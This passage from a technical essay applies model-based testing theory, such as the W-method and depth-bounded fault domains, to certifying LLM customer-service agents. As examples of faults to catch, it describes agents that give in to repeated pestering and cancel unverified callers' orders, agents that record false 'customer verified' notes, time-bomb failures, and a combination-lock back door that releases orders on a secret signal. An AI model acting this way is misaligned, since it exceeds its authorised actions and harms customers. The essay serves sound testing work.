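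Coding agents need a more thorough reset. *SWE-Residual* (2026) starts them from the unfinished work of earlier agents. For command-line tasks, it recreates that starting point by replaying the earlier agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment, saving the state of the whole machine, including live processes, and then checking that the result is usable. Many testers skip that check or do not report it. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* describes one self-contained environment whose published sources mention no check that all the relevant state was restored, and another, built on secure virtual machines, whose sources do not fully explain what is restored between attempts.

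The implementation must not change during testing, so the model version, prompt and tools have to stay the same for the whole suite. The clock also has to stay fixed if the policy depends on the time, for example if it allows cancellations only within a day of purchase.

Restoring everything between sessions does not catch the agent that writes "customer verified" in its notes, because it wipes notes that real sessions keep. The tester can catch this agent by restoring everything before a test but treating the opening of a new session within the test as an ordinary input, n, which should lead from every state to U. This adds ten inputs to the end of the checking sequence: n yc from P, n yc from U, and i n yc to cover V. The agent with the note fails on the first n yc. It wrote the note when a caller identified themselves during the first 41 inputs, so in the new session yc produces nothing-pending,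 ask-confirm, although the new caller has not identified themselves.

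## Why the number of states must be bounded, and what a context does to the bound

The W-method's suites and the checking sequence both require a limit on the number of states in the implementation. An ordinary program keeps its state in variables that a programmer declared. An agent also has a context, which records what the caller has said, so it can enter states that nobody designed.

### Time bombs

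Without a bound on the number of states, no finite test suite is complete. A faulty agent could use a counter to pass every test, following the table until the longest test has ended and then answering every later input with "cancelled".

Peleska (2008), in *A Formal Introduction to Model-Based Testing*, calls this the "time-bomb problem" and mentions a counter overflow as one hidden condition that could trigger the failure. Any particular failure of this kind occurs after a fixed number of inputs, so some test catches it. But the tester has to choose the suite first, and for every suite there is an agent that fails only after more inputs than any of its tests contains.

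A limit on the number of states rules out faults that appear only after a very long run of steps, because an agent needs states to count the steps. Without such a limit, according to Peleska, testing cannot establish that a system is equivalent to its specification. Peleska therefore describes the W-method as "grey-box" rather than black-box testing, since the tester must already know the maximum number of states the system can have. In Peleska's example, the specification has two states and a faulty implementation has a hidden third. The test that exposes the fault is in the suite that allows for one extra state but not in the suite that allows for none.

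An agent's context limit could change its behaviour late in a long conversation. With a window of 200,000 tokens and 300 tokens per exchange, the harness has to start pruning or summarising after about 667 exchanges. If a summary left out that the caller is unverified, the agent might behave differently from then on. The W-method's longest test for the cancellation agent has k + 4 inputs, so it would reach a 668th input only at k = 664, where the formula gives about 10^401 sequences.

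### Combination locks

Even with a limit on the number of states, every complete test suite grows exponentially with k. The reason is Moore's combination locks, which are agents that go wrong only on a secret sequence of k + 1 inputs. A cleverer tester cannot avoid this growth, because a lock behaves like a correct agent until it has received the whole sequence.

Suppose k = 3 and the secret is xyyc. Each correct input moves the agent one state further along, and a wrong one returns it to its ordinary states. All the outputs match the table until the final c, which produces ask-confirm for a caller who has not identified themselves. A tester who sends xyyi gets the first three inputs right but sees only what the table predicts, as does a tester who gets none of them right. Choosing later inputs based on earlier outputs therefore does not help, and finding the secret can take 256 tries. If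 the agent gave some sign after each correct input, the tester could find the secret one position at a time, in at most 16 tries.

Locks are hard to find even if the tester gives up the guarantee. With k = 20 there are about 4.4 trillion possible secrets, so a million inputs can cover at most one in 4.4 million of them. Yannakakis uses the same example for a different task, working out the structure of an unknown machine with n states. Even a tester who knows that the machine is a lock has |I|^(n−1) combinations to try, about 16.8 million for 13 states and four inputs.

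Few honest mistakes look like a lock, but someone building a back door to make the harness release orders on a private signal would write something very close to one. However unlikely locks are, the tester must run the tests needed to catch them, because a suite is complete only if it catches every faulty machine in the fault domain.

This allows very few extra states. For the cancellation agent, a million replies are enough for k = 6, or nine states in all, and a billion are enough for k = 10, or thirteen states.

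Vaandrager and Melse find the long interest in such suites somewhat surprising, because a black-box tester typically has no sensible way to justify so small a limit. Each yes-or-no variable in the implementation can double the number of states. Suppose the shop's harness also recorded whether the caller is a member, whether they have an open complaint and whether they accept marketing emails. The three states could become 24, and the formula for k = 21 gives 141 trillion sequences. As early as 1964, Hennie wrote that such experiments would need further work before the number of states could "increase appreciably".

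### An agent that gives in

A lock's secret can also be something an impatient customer would try. Suppose the agent refuses an unidentified caller's cancellation request r times, then gives in and asks for confirmation. If the caller says "yes", the order is cancelled. This is a lock whose secret is the cancellation request c repeated r + 1 times. This fault is plausible in a language model, which rereads the whole argument before each reply.

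In the fault's state machine, the single state U becomes U₀, U₁, …, Uᵣ, where the subscript counts the refusals so far. In each of these except the last, c produces ask-ID and raises the count by one. In Uᵣ, c produces ask-confirm and leads to P. Identifying leads to V as usual, and a logout or a stray "yes" resets the count to zero. The agent has r extra states, and the shortest test it fails is c repeated r + 1 times.

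The W-method's longest run of cancellation requests from U has k + 2 inputs, made up of the k + 1 arbitrary inputs, all of them c, and the c from W. The suite therefore catches the fault only if k is at least r − 1, which is one less than the number of extra states because W contains c. If the agent instead went wrong when the caller logged out after r refusals, the tester would need k = r.

| Refusals before giving in (r) | Smallest k that catches it | Sequences in the formula | Inputs to send | Time at two seconds per reply |
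|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 62 | 2 minutes |
| 3 | 2 | 510 | 1,632 | 54 minutes |
| 5 | 4 | 8,190 | 36,352 | 20 hours |
| 10 | 9 | 8,388,606 | 63,438,848 | 4 years |
| 20 | 19 | 8.8 trillion | 121 trillion | 7.7 million years |

A tester who suspected this fault could find it for r = 20 with a single test of 21 inputs, in 42 seconds. If the 62 inputs of the smallest suite were used for one long run of cancellation requests, they would catch the fault for every r up to 61. But the suite never sends more than two cancellation requests in a row to an agent in U.

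But the long run tries only one sequence. It would miss an agent that gives in when the caller alternates between asking to cancel and saying "yes". A tester can add a test for that, and for every other form of pestering that comes to mind. These tests are all worth running, but they cover only the faults that someone thought of.

An ordinary program would need a counter to have this fault, and a reviewer could find that counter in the code. The agent can have the fault without one, because the transcript already contains every refusal.

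### How many states an agent has

*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) describes an agent in a form that makes its states easy to locate. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ, holds a memory mₜ and chooses an action

aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ).

A second function then updates the memory:

mₜ₊₁ = μ(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ).

If π and μ are deterministic, this is a Mealy machine whose state is the memory m, though it may have infinitely many states. For a language-model agent, μ covers both context management and any external stores. The number of states is the number of values m can take.

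If the context is the only memory, the number of states is finite. A window of 200,000 tokens over a vocabulary of 100,000 allows 100,000^200,000 = 10^1,000,000 different full contexts. Shorter contexts add little to the total, because each length has only a hundred-thousandth as many contexts as the length one token longer.

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) prove in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that a language model on its own, with a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K, is equivalent to a Markov chain whose states are all the token sequences of length up to K. A Markov chain moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. For GPT-3, they put the number of transitions with non-zero probability at about 10^9632, against 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text. They wrote out the whole chain for a toy model with two tokens and a window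 of three, and prompted the model with all 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 contexts.

Viriyasuthee (2026), in *Computability of Agentic Systems*, proves that a language model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite state machine if its output is deterministic. So for an agent with no other memory, the number of states is bounded, as the W-method assumes, and the tester can calculate the bound. But the bound is too large to be useful, because the W-method's longest tests would have about 10^1,000,000 inputs each, and there would be about 4^(10^1,000,000) tests. Peleska similarly says that hardware makes every computer finite, but that the resulting limit is far too large for any practical equivalence test.

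Most of those contexts are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates that the number of plausible ones is on the order of T × b^(K−1), where b is the number of tokens that could reasonably come next at each point. Even if b were 10, there would be about 10^200,004 plausible contexts. The tester also could not safely ignore the implausible ones, since a caller can paste gibberish into the chat.

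External memory further increases the number of states. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes memory that an agent uses within a task from memory that it carries across tasks. An agent with the second kind can keep its notes after the context that produced them is gone, and continue adding to them. One gigabyte of notes can take about 10^2,400,000,000 different values. If the size of the store is not limited, the agent's number of states has no bound.

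### Contexts that lead to the same behaviour

The completeness theorem requires a bound only on the number of groups of contexts that behave differently, not on the number of raw contexts, because equivalent states count as one. A correct cancellation agent has exactly three such groups. If one caller chats about the weather before identifying themselves and another identifies themselves immediately, both contexts belong with V.

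The difference between the two counts can be large even in conventional systems. Lee and Yannakakis discuss state machines extended with variables, such as the specification of the network standard IEEE 802.2 LLC, which has 14 named states. They call each combination of a state and variable values a configuration, and report that such machines typically have hundreds of thousands of configurations. An algorithm can merge the configurations that allow the same transitions, which may leave a much smaller machine. But the algorithm needs the written conditions and assignments, which a tester does not have for a black box.

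Tests can show only that there are more groups than the tester thought. Two contexts belong to different groups if some continuation produces different outputs from them. Even if every continuation tried so far produces the same outputs from both, a longer one may still separate them.

The agent that gives in after 20 refusals shows how long this can take. A fresh session and one in which the agent has already refused once respond identically to every sequence of up to 19 inputs. They differ only at the 20th further cancellation request, when the agent in the older session gives in and the agent in the fresh session refuses for the 20th time.

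With a limit of m groups, the tester could eventually stop, because two states of an m-state machine that agree on all sequences of m − 1 inputs agree on every sequence. The tests can therefore determine how many groups there are, but only if the tester already has a limit on the number.

The tester needs a reason to believe that the agent would sort contexts into few groups, treating those in each group alike, even if it were faulty. A conforming agent has just three groups, but assuming that this agent does too would be circular, because the suite is supposed to establish that it conforms. For conventional software, the tester may find a reason in the code, which shows which stored values affect which decisions. A language model takes its whole context as input, and any part of it might affect the reply. Small models built from logs do not provide a bound either. The machines in *Automata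 from Agent Traces* have only 7 to 43 states, but they summarise recorded runs and put no upper limit on what the agent can do.

### Agents with restricted memory

A developer can also build the agent with a small memory. In *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025) classify agents by the memory that the harness lets them keep between steps, which a reviewer can check in the code. They define a trace as a sequence of pairs, each containing an input and the action the agent took in response. They then ask which traces are possible, meaning which have a probability above zero.

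| Memory kept between steps | Possible traces | Example | Number of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fixed, finite amount | regular | rule-based workflows in tools such as n8n | finite |
| a stack with no size limit | context-free | a manager that delegates subtasks and resumes when they return | unlimited |
| a store that can grow and that the agent can read and write anywhere | recursively enumerable | an Auto-GPT-style agent with its own files | unlimited |

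A finite state machine can recognise a regular set of traces. For a context-free set, the machine also needs a stack, a memory in which it can reach only the most recently added item. For a recursively enumerable set, some program can list all its traces, but there may be no program that can always tell whether a given trace is on the list. The third result also holds in reverse, so for any recursively enumerable set of traces, some agent of this kind produces exactly that set.

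Koohestani and colleagues illustrate the classes with three designs for an agent that books a flight to London for under $500, all using the same tools. The first fills slots for the destination, date and budget, each from a finite list of values, then confirms and books. The second can interrupt itself. If the customer asks it to check their calendar before booking, it puts that subtask on the stack, completes it and returns to where it was. The third searches, makes notes, rereads them and searches again, with no limit on how many times it repeats this.

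Only the first design has a state bound. The second has infinitely many configurations because subtasks can contain further subtasks to any depth, but algorithms can still determine from the agent's description whether it can reach a forbidden action. For agents of the third kind, no general algorithm can determine this, even from the complete source code, unless the developer restricts the memory or the number of steps.

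A limit on steps can make exhaustive testing practical if it is tight enough. Suppose the harness closes every session after ten messages and then restores everything to its starting point. No fault can then take more than ten inputs to trigger, so a tester can run all 4^10 = 1,048,576 sequences of that length without assuming anything about the number of states. Each further message multiplies the number of sequences by four, so a limit of 20 messages would require about 1.1 trillion.

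If every agent in a team has a fixed memory, the team's states are combinations of its members' states, so three agents with ten states each may have 1,000 together. If the agents share a store that can grow without limit, the team belongs to the third class even though each member on its own belongs to the first.

To belong to the first class, an agent needs a finite set of control states and finite lists of inputs and actions. Its harness must also keep everything that can influence a later decision in the control state. If the model that the tester analyses gives two of the agent's configurations the same label, both must allow the same actions and lead to the same labels for every input. Koohestani and colleagues also assume that the model gives every permitted move a nonzero probability.

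The name of an agent's design pattern is not enough to tell whether the agent satisfies these conditions. Koohestani and colleagues put ReAct, a common pattern in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools, in the first class if the agent rereads only a fixed window of its history, and in the third if it can accumulate and reread an unlimited amount. Viriyasuthee assumes a different kind of memory, treating ReAct as a hierarchy of subtasks, each with a finite context, and finds it equivalent to a machine with a stack.

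Membership of the first class also guarantees neither a small number of states nor correct behavior. A window of 200,000 tokens is a finite amount of memory, so an agent that rereads its whole window can qualify even though it has 10^1,000,000 possible contexts. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that the context acts as an implicit memory, and that their results hold only if no information outside the intended memory can affect decisions. The classes describe what the harness permits, not what the model tends to choose. If the harness allows the agent to book without confirmation, the set includes traces in which it does so, and a regular set can contain many such violations.

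For the cancellation agent to have only the three states in the table, the harness would have to update the stage itself and build each prompt from the standing instructions, the name of the current stage and the caller's latest message, discarding the rest of the conversation. The model could not count refusals, because its prompt would never include an earlier one, and a tester could justify k = 0 by pointing to the code that builds the prompt. The agent would also be tiresome to talk to, because if a caller said "no, the other one", it would have no record of what the caller meant.

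The harness could relax this by adding the labels of the caller's last w inputs to the prompt. The model could then count at most w refusals, so the suite for k = w − 1 would catch any agent that gives in after counting them. This works only if the prompt leaves out the agent's own replies. Otherwise the model could write "for the fifth time, I need your email address", read it at the next turn and keep counting indefinitely, however small w is.

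Even counting only their labels, there are over a million possible sequences of ten past inputs, far too many for a suite based on the number of states. But if the code tracks the stage correctly, each of the resulting states is within ten inputs of a state that the state cover reaches, so the tester can bound the depth of the extra states instead of their number.

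## Limiting how deep extra states lie instead of how many there are

The W-method's proof uses the limit on the number of states only to show that every state of the implementation lies within k inputs of a state that A reaches. A tester can assume this directly instead of the limit. The tests stay the same and the rest of the proof still holds, but the certificate covers far more machines. Vaandrager and Melse worked out this change and present it as the solution to the problem Hennie raised in 1964.

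### Two fault domains

The first fault domain, U_k^A, contains every machine in which every state can be reached by a sequence from A followed by at most k inputs. For the cancellation agent, A = {ε, i, ic}, and for k = 2 there are 53 different such sequences, none longer than four inputs. The tester therefore assumes that after any conversation, however long, the agent behaves exactly as it does after one of these 53.

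Each of the 53 sequences may lead to a different state, so the agent may have up to 53 states. The number comes from counting continuations. The three sequences in A have 12 continuations of one input, two of which (i and ic) are already in A. That leaves ten new sequences, each with four continuations of its own, and 3 + 10 + 40 = 53. In general, if A has n sequences, includes every prefix of each, and there are l inputs, the largest machine in the domain has

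n + (1 + l + … + l^(k−1)) × (nl − n + 1)

states. For the FreeBSD TCP server, with 55 states and 13 inputs, k = 2 gives 9,309 states. A limit on the number of states would allow only 57 for the same suite.

| k | Sequences in the formula | Most states, counting extra states | Most states, limiting depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 126 | 4 | 13 |
| 2 | 510 | 5 | 53 |
| 3 | 2,046 | 6 | 213 |
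| 5 | 32,766 | 8 | 3,413 |

The last column gives the size of the largest machine in the domain, but much smaller machines can be outside the domain. For example, an agent with six states is outside the domain for k = 2 if its three extra states form a chain, each reachable only from the one before.

The first domain also leaves out some machines that the old limit included. Suppose an agent has three states, but i and ic both lead to V, and the third state is reached only after a logout. For k = 0, this agent has few enough states, but its third state lies too deep. Vaandrager and Melse therefore add a second domain, U^A, which contains every machine in which two different sequences from A reach equivalent states. These machines are easy to catch, however many states they have. In the specification, a "yes" produces nothing-pending after i and cancelled after ic. An agent that is in equivalent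 states after both sequences gives the same output each time, so it fails either iy or icy.

A suite is k-A-complete if it is complete for both domains. Every machine with at most |A| + k states belongs to at least one of them, so the new guarantee includes the old one. The generalised W-method of Kocsis and colleagues similarly does not define the fault domain by machine size.

The gain is large for the agent whose harness tracks the stage correctly and shows the model only the labels of the caller's last few inputs. If it remembers two labels, it has up to 25 states. Under the old assumption the tester would need k = 22 and about 563 trillion sequences. But every state lies within two inputs of one that A reaches, so the 510 sequences for k = 2 are complete. (This still assumes that the model is deterministic and that its reply does not depend on the caller's wording.)

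A certificate of this kind has to name the state cover A, because the tester measures depth from it. Vaandrager and Melse give a three-state specification with inputs a and b, where either {ε, a, aa} or {ε, b, bb} can serve as the state cover. A suite built from the second cover is complete for all machines with at most three states. But a larger faulty machine in which a and aa lead to the same state passes that suite, though any suite built from the first cover would catch it.

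### Checking a suite for k-A-completeness

Vaandrager and Melse also give a condition that a tester can check for a suite produced by any method. The check uses an observation tree, which has a node for every prefix of a test, including the empty one. Each branch is labelled with an input and its output. The tester can take the outputs from the specification, because an implementation that passes the suite produces the same ones.

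Two nodes q and r are apart, written q # r, if the tests apply some input sequence from both and the outputs differ. The implementation must then be in different states at the two nodes. Nodes that are not apart may also represent different states, if the tests include no input sequence that distinguishes them.

The tester chooses a basis B, a set of nodes that are all apart from one another and that includes every node on the way to its members. For the cancellation agent, the basis is ε, i and ic. The ten nodes one input beyond the basis form the level F⁰, the 40 nodes one input further form F¹, and so on. F^(<k) contains the levels before F^k. The candidate set C(q) of a node q contains the basis nodes not apart from q, and q is identified if C(q) has exactly one member.

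The suite is k-A-complete, where A contains the sequences that lead to the basis, if it meets four requirements:

- The basis has as many nodes as the specification has states.
- The tests try every input at every node in B and F^(<k).
- Every node in F^k is identified.
- For every q in F^k and every r in F^(<k), either C(q) = C(r) or q # r.

The fourth requirement catches a fault that tests can miss when they send different inputs at two nodes. Suppose they send only c at node r and see ask-ID, which identifies r with U, and send only y at node q and see cancelled, which identifies q with P. Both outputs are correct, but a faulty agent could be in the same state at both nodes, one in which it asks for identification when the caller requests a cancellation but cancels an order when the caller says "yes". No state in the specification does both. To meet the requirement, the tests must send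 the same sequence at both nodes, chosen so that the correct outputs differ. The faulty agent would respond the same way at both nodes and so fail one of the tests.

The check compares every pair of nodes in the tree, so its running time grows with the square of the number of nodes. The cancellation suite for k = 2 has 533 nodes, which a computer can compare almost instantly. Vaandrager and Melse consider the check practical for typical protocol models when k is 2 or 3, but larger benchmarks already produce trees with millions of nodes. The requirements are sufficient but not necessary, so a suite that fails the check may still be k-A-complete.

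### Why some shorter suites lose the guarantee

The W, Wp and HSI methods all produce k-A-complete suites. The W-method applies all of W at every relevant node, so any two nodes with different counterparts are tested with a sequence that separates those counterparts. In the HSI-method, the sets for any two states share a sequence that separates them. The Wp-method uses smaller sets at the nodes in F^k but applies all of W at earlier nodes. If q is in F^k and r is an earlier node, the sequence that separates q from r's counterpart is therefore also applied at r.

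Three later methods, H, SPY and SPYH, rely on the state limit to reduce the number of tests. The H-method compares two frontier nodes only if one lies on the path to the other. With at most n + k states this is enough, because a path that goes k + 1 inputs beyond the basis must visit some state twice. Without that limit, the same extra state can appear on two separate branches that the method never compares.

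Vaandrager and Melse show how SPYH fails using a turnstile that a coin (c) unlocks and a push (p) locks again. SPYH generates the tests cccp, ccpp, cppp, pcpcp and ppp, which catch every faulty turnstile with up to three states. But a faulty turnstile with five states, all within one input of those that A = {ε, c} reaches, passes all five tests and gives a wrong output on cpcp. The test pcpcp contains that sequence, but only after an initial push. This push leaves the specified turnstile in the same state but moves the faulty one to another state, from which the rest of the test gives the correct outputs.

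The W-method's suite for k = 1 includes cpcp, which combines c from the state cover, pc in the middle and p from W. Once tests that are prefixes of others are removed, the suite has six tests with 22 inputs in total. The SPYH suite has 20 inputs, so here it saves two inputs but loses the guarantee for the larger domain. An agent's tester should be wary of that trade, since a small limit on the number of states is the hardest assumption to defend.

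### Shallow and deep faults in agents

A correct cancellation agent always belongs to the new domain, because its contexts behave like U, V or P and A reaches all three. The assumption therefore restricts only faulty agents. It requires that if an agent ever reaches a state unlike the specified ones, a short conversation can reach that state too.

This is plausible for faults that occur soon after a known step of the workflow. For example, the agent may mishandle the first request after a logout, or lose track of a pending cancellation when the caller identifies themselves again. The retail agent that cancelled the $360.55 order before asking for confirmation failed on the first cancellation request, so a test with k = 0 would expose it. An agent may have many such faults, each with its own extra states, without the tester needing a larger k.

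The new assumption does not help with faults that build up over many turns. In the agent that gives in after r refusals, the extra states form a chain, so the depth of the last one equals their number. Combination locks are chains too, which is why any k-A-complete suite still grows exponentially with k. A fault that appears only when the harness first summarises a long context takes hundreds of inputs to reach.

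A tester who suspects a particular long pattern can add it to A, because the W-method's proof allows A to contain more than one sequence for each state. If the tester adds c, cc and so on up to twenty cancellation requests in a row, A has 23 sequences, and the formula for k = 0 gives 23 × 5 × 2 = 230 tests. At two seconds per reply, these take less than three hours, compared with millions of years with the original A. They are complete for every agent in which each state is reached by one of the 23 sequences, including agents that give in after up to 20 refusals. But the tester has to think of each pattern first.

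### Assumptions about which inputs matter

Another way to reduce the number of tests is to assume that some inputs never lead to extra states. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) applies this idea to programs that build a state machine from a system's responses and then test whether it is right. In its toy example, a coffee machine has four inputs, two of which have no effect in the current model. Leaving those two out of the middle part of each test cuts the suite for k = 2 from 112 tests to 12.

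They propose three rules for choosing the middle inputs:

- Keep only inputs that change the state somewhere in the model, apart from moves into a dead end.
- Keep only inputs that can still change the state from the current point onwards, which drops login steps after the login.
- Keep together the inputs that the model uses in the same group of states.

Each rule gives a suite that is complete for a smaller fault domain, in which the remaining inputs are enough to reach every extra state that is not a dead end. Kruger and colleagues point out that a black-box tester cannot check whether the real system belongs to that domain, so they mix the short suites with the full one and favour the suites that have found mistakes before. On 23 models of components in chip-making machines, with a budget of 100 million input symbols, the learning algorithm learned 12 models in at least 80% of runs with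 the mixture, compared with 3 using the full suite alone. On standard protocol models the gain was small.

For agents, the first rule can remove the tests that matter most, because persistent callers repeat requests that do not change the state in the specification. Suppose the shop's specification had a fifth input, a request about another customer's order, which the agent must always refuse. The refusal never changes the state, so the rule would drop this input from most of the middle part. The tests would then contain at most two such requests in a row, and an agent that gave in to the third could pass.

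A safer assumption is that a session returns only errors once it has ended. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026), in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, study systems in which a known error output is followed only by more errors, as when a network connection has closed. They prove that a tester can end every test at its first error and the suite will still be complete for all such systems in the original fault domain. An agent's harness could provide this property by closing the session when it hands the caller to a human, and a reviewer could confirm it in the code. If the model only outputs a message saying that the conversation is over, the property isn't guaranteed, because the model may respond to the next message as usual.

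The experiments by Kruger and colleagues also show that a wrong assumption can lead to a wrong model. Some of their learning programs relied on a description of which input sequences do not lead to errors. In tests on models of TLS, a protocol for secure internet connections, the researchers redirected four transitions in a correct description. The program that treated every sequence the description ruled out as an error then learned a wrong model in 55.6% of runs. The same program made no mistakes with a cautious description that people had written from the published standard.

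### How suites perform outside their fault domain

A complete suite may find many faults even in systems that break its assumptions. Hübner, Huang and Peleska (2015), in *Experimental Evaluation of a Novel Equivalence Class Partition Testing Strategy*, measured this on two safety controllers. One warns a train driver about speeding and brakes if necessary, and the other decides when to fire an airbag. They wrote a correct Java program for each (148 and 70 lines) and used a tool to introduce one small error at a time, such as a changed comparison or a deleted statement. After discarding changes that didn't affect behaviour, they had 351 faulty speed monitors and 199 faulty airbag controllers. They report that about half of these faulty programs lay outside the fault domain.

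They grouped the controllers' numerical inputs into finitely many classes and applied the W-method with no extra states. For comparison, they ran the same number of random tests of the same lengths.

| Controller and input classes | Tests | Faulty programs caught by the complete suite | Caught by random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed monitor, coarsest classes | 21 | 62% | 34% |
| Speed monitor, one class per condition in the model | 186 | 87% | 63% |
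| Speed monitor, boundary values added | 610 | 93% | 80% |
| Airbag, coarsest classes | 368 | 89% | 66% |
| Airbag, boundary values added | 3,248 | 99% | 68% |

When the tester also picked a fresh random value from the class each time, the suites with boundary values caught every faulty program.

The airbag results fit the idea of measuring depth from A. Random testing still found only about 68% of the faults with nearly ten times as many tests, because the remaining faults appear only after long, specific sequences. The W-method's suite reached most of those faults without allowing for any extra states, because the state cover already leads through the specified steps. Similarly, a fault at the end of a long booking procedure need not be far from A if the procedure is in the specification.

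These figures provide little evidence about faults that are deep even when measured from A, because a single changed statement in a short program seldom creates a long chain of new states. Hübner and colleagues note that their random choice of values would not help with an error at the end of a loop-free path longer than any in the specification. They suggest adding a random sequence to the end of each test, and say that evaluating this would require more complex faults. The experiment is therefore better evidence about an agent's harness, which is ordinary code, than about a model whose input grows with the conversation.

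### Measuring the depth of real faults

Vaandrager and Melse leave open how often faulty versions of real systems fall inside the new domain for a small k and a sensible A. They suggest going back to the faulty controllers and counting the detected faults that lie outside the old domain but inside the new one.

The measurement would start with agents already known to be faulty. Some could come from real use, and researchers could make others by removing a rule from the prompt or a detail from the summaries. For each agent, they would find the shortest input sequence that triggers the fault and count the inputs after its longest prefix in A. If the count is at most k + 1, the W-method's suite contains that sequence and catches the fault, whatever else the agent does. Testers could then use the share of faults at each depth to see how many more faults each increase in k would catch.

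Checking whether a faulty agent belongs to the domain takes more work, because the assumption covers all its states. For k = 2, researchers could send every three-input continuation after each of the 53 short conversations, which takes 3,392 tests. They would then hold longer conversations of, say, 50 messages and send the same 64 continuations after each. If the responses after some long conversation differ from those after every short one, the agent lies outside the domain. A match is weaker evidence, because a longer continuation might still reveal a difference.

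If the extra states in most faulty agents turned out to be shallow, a tester could cite that record to defend a small k, but it would support only a probable claim about the next agent. If long conversations kept producing new behaviour, the developer would have to restrict how much history the model can see.

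## Turning conversation into a finite set of inputs and outputs

Every suite so far has used the four inputs in the cancellation table: i, c, y and x. Real customers type sentences, and there are too many possible ones to test. The W-method tries every input in every state it reaches, so the tester first has to sort all possible messages into a finite set of labels and choose at least one message to send for each label. The tester also has to sort everything the agent might do in response into a finite set of outputs. Testers call this sorting an abstraction, and a mistake in it can invalidate a certificate even if the agent has few states.

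### Machines that accept any number

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models, because sensors and payment systems deliver numbers. Huang and Peleska (2026), in *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines*, solve it for machines whose transitions carry guards, which are conditions on the input such as x > 0. The output can be a function of the input, such as 2x. One of their examples accepts any integer x and starts in q₀:

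| State | Guard | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | x ≤ 0 | 0 | q₀ |
| q₀ | x > 0 | 2x | q₁ |
| q₁ | x is even | x | q₂ |
| q₁ | x is odd | x + 1 | q₃ |
| q₂ | x is even | x² | q₂ |
| q₂ | x is odd | 2x | q₃ |
| q₃ | −10 < x < 10 | 0 | q₂ |
| q₃ | any other x | 0 | q₃ |

The machine has six different guards and five output functions (0, x, x², 2x and x + 1). If the tester knows that the implementation uses only these guards and functions, though perhaps in the wrong places, then four inputs (−11, −2, 7 and 14) can represent all the integers.

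Huang and Peleska call a finite set of inputs representative if it meets two requirements:

- If some input satisfies two guards at once, the set contains such an input.
- If two output functions differ anywhere on the inputs that satisfy both guards, the set contains one of those inputs on which they differ.

Each guard also counts as a pair with itself, so the set contains at least one input for every guard.

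The overlaps matter if the implementation checks the wrong property in q₁. Suppose it outputs x and moves to q₂ if x ≤ 0, and outputs x + 1 and moves to q₃ if x > 0. A tester who tried only −2 and 7 in q₁ would exercise both transitions but miss the fault, because −2 is both even and negative, and 7 is both odd and positive. To reveal the fault, the tester needs a number such as 14, which is even and positive. If the tester sends 7 and then 14, both outputs should be 14, but this implementation gives 14 and 15.

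Two output functions can also give the same result for an input. Doubling and squaring both turn 2 into 4, so testing only with 2 would miss an implementation that doubles where it should square. The five functions give five different results for each of the four chosen inputs. For 14, the results are 0, 14, 196, 28 and 15.

Restricted to these four inputs, the example is an ordinary Mealy machine, and any complete method can test it. If the implementation has no extra states, the W-method needs 13 tests with 44 inputs in total. The implementation's behaviour on those 44 inputs then determines its behaviour on every sequence of integers.

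### Why the representatives are enough

Huang and Peleska prove that if two machines agree on every sequence of representative inputs, they agree on every sequence of inputs. At each step of any sequence of integers, the specification and the implementation each follow a guard, possibly the same one. The current integer satisfies both guards, so the representative set also contains an input that satisfies both. If the two output functions differ on any input that satisfies both guards, the tester can choose a representative on which they differ.

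If we replace every integer in the sequence with its representative, each machine passes through the same states as before, and the two machines' outputs match because they agree on representatives. The two output functions at each step therefore agree everywhere on the overlap, including at the original integer.

With r guards and t output functions, there are r(r + 1)/2 pairs of guards, including each guard with itself, and t(t − 1)/2 pairs of functions. One input for each combination is enough, so some representative set has at most

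max{ r(r + 1)/2, r(r + 1)t(t − 1)/4 }

inputs. For the integer example this gives 210, although four suffice. If every output is a fixed label, as in the cancellation table, any input in an overlap separates any two different outputs, and r(r + 1)/2 inputs are enough.

### What the tester must know in advance

The theorem replaces an infinite set of inputs with a finite one, but it requires more prior knowledge than the W-method alone. Besides a bound on the number of states, the tester needs a finite list of guards and a finite list of output functions that together can describe what the implementation does. Its code does not have to contain those guards. The implementation must also be deterministic and have a reliable reset.

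For ordinary code, the lists can be realistic. Suppose the shop's harness must send refunds above $100 to a manager. A tester worried about a mistake at the boundary could list the guards "at most 100", "above 100", "below 100" and "at least 100". For refunds in whole dollars, the amounts $99, $100 and $101 are enough to test all four. These tests would miss a special rule for refunds of exactly $437, because no guard on the list describes it, but a reviewer could look for such a rule in the code.

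Nobody can make such a list for a language model. In the cancellation table, the guard for c is "the message asks to cancel". Testing "cancel my booking" covers every message that satisfies this guard only if the agent gives them all the same output and moves to an equivalent state after each. The model might respond differently to polite questions, to messages in Portuguese, or to some combination of features that has no name. Each difference amounts to another guard in the implementation, and the tester would need a message from every overlap between guards.

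Giving each possible message its own guard would satisfy the theorem, since the context limit makes the number of messages finite, but there would be too many to test. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different ten-token messages. Two messages also can't be treated as equivalent just because they get the same immediate reply. The agent keeps each message in its context, so two cancellation requests might get the same reply and still lead to different responses to the next "yes".

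### How much wording changes what agents do

Researchers have measured how rewording instructions affects many agents, and the effect ranges from almost nothing to the loss of half an agent's successes. Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) report some of the largest effects in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*. They produced 6,554 paraphrases of 226 instructions for a simulated household, such as "put a book in sidetable". The models, none larger than 24 billion parameters, had success rates 21% to 52% lower, in relative terms, on the paraphrases than on the original instructions.

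Most of the drop in performance came from synonyms for objects, such as "novel" for "book". Agents trained by reinforcement learning on the original instructions picked up the object over 90% of the time when the instruction used its usual name, but only 20% to 56% of the time when it used a synonym. The larger of these models could match the synonym to the right object nearly 80% of the time when asked directly. Passing a vocabulary quiz therefore does not show that an agent will act correctly on a word.

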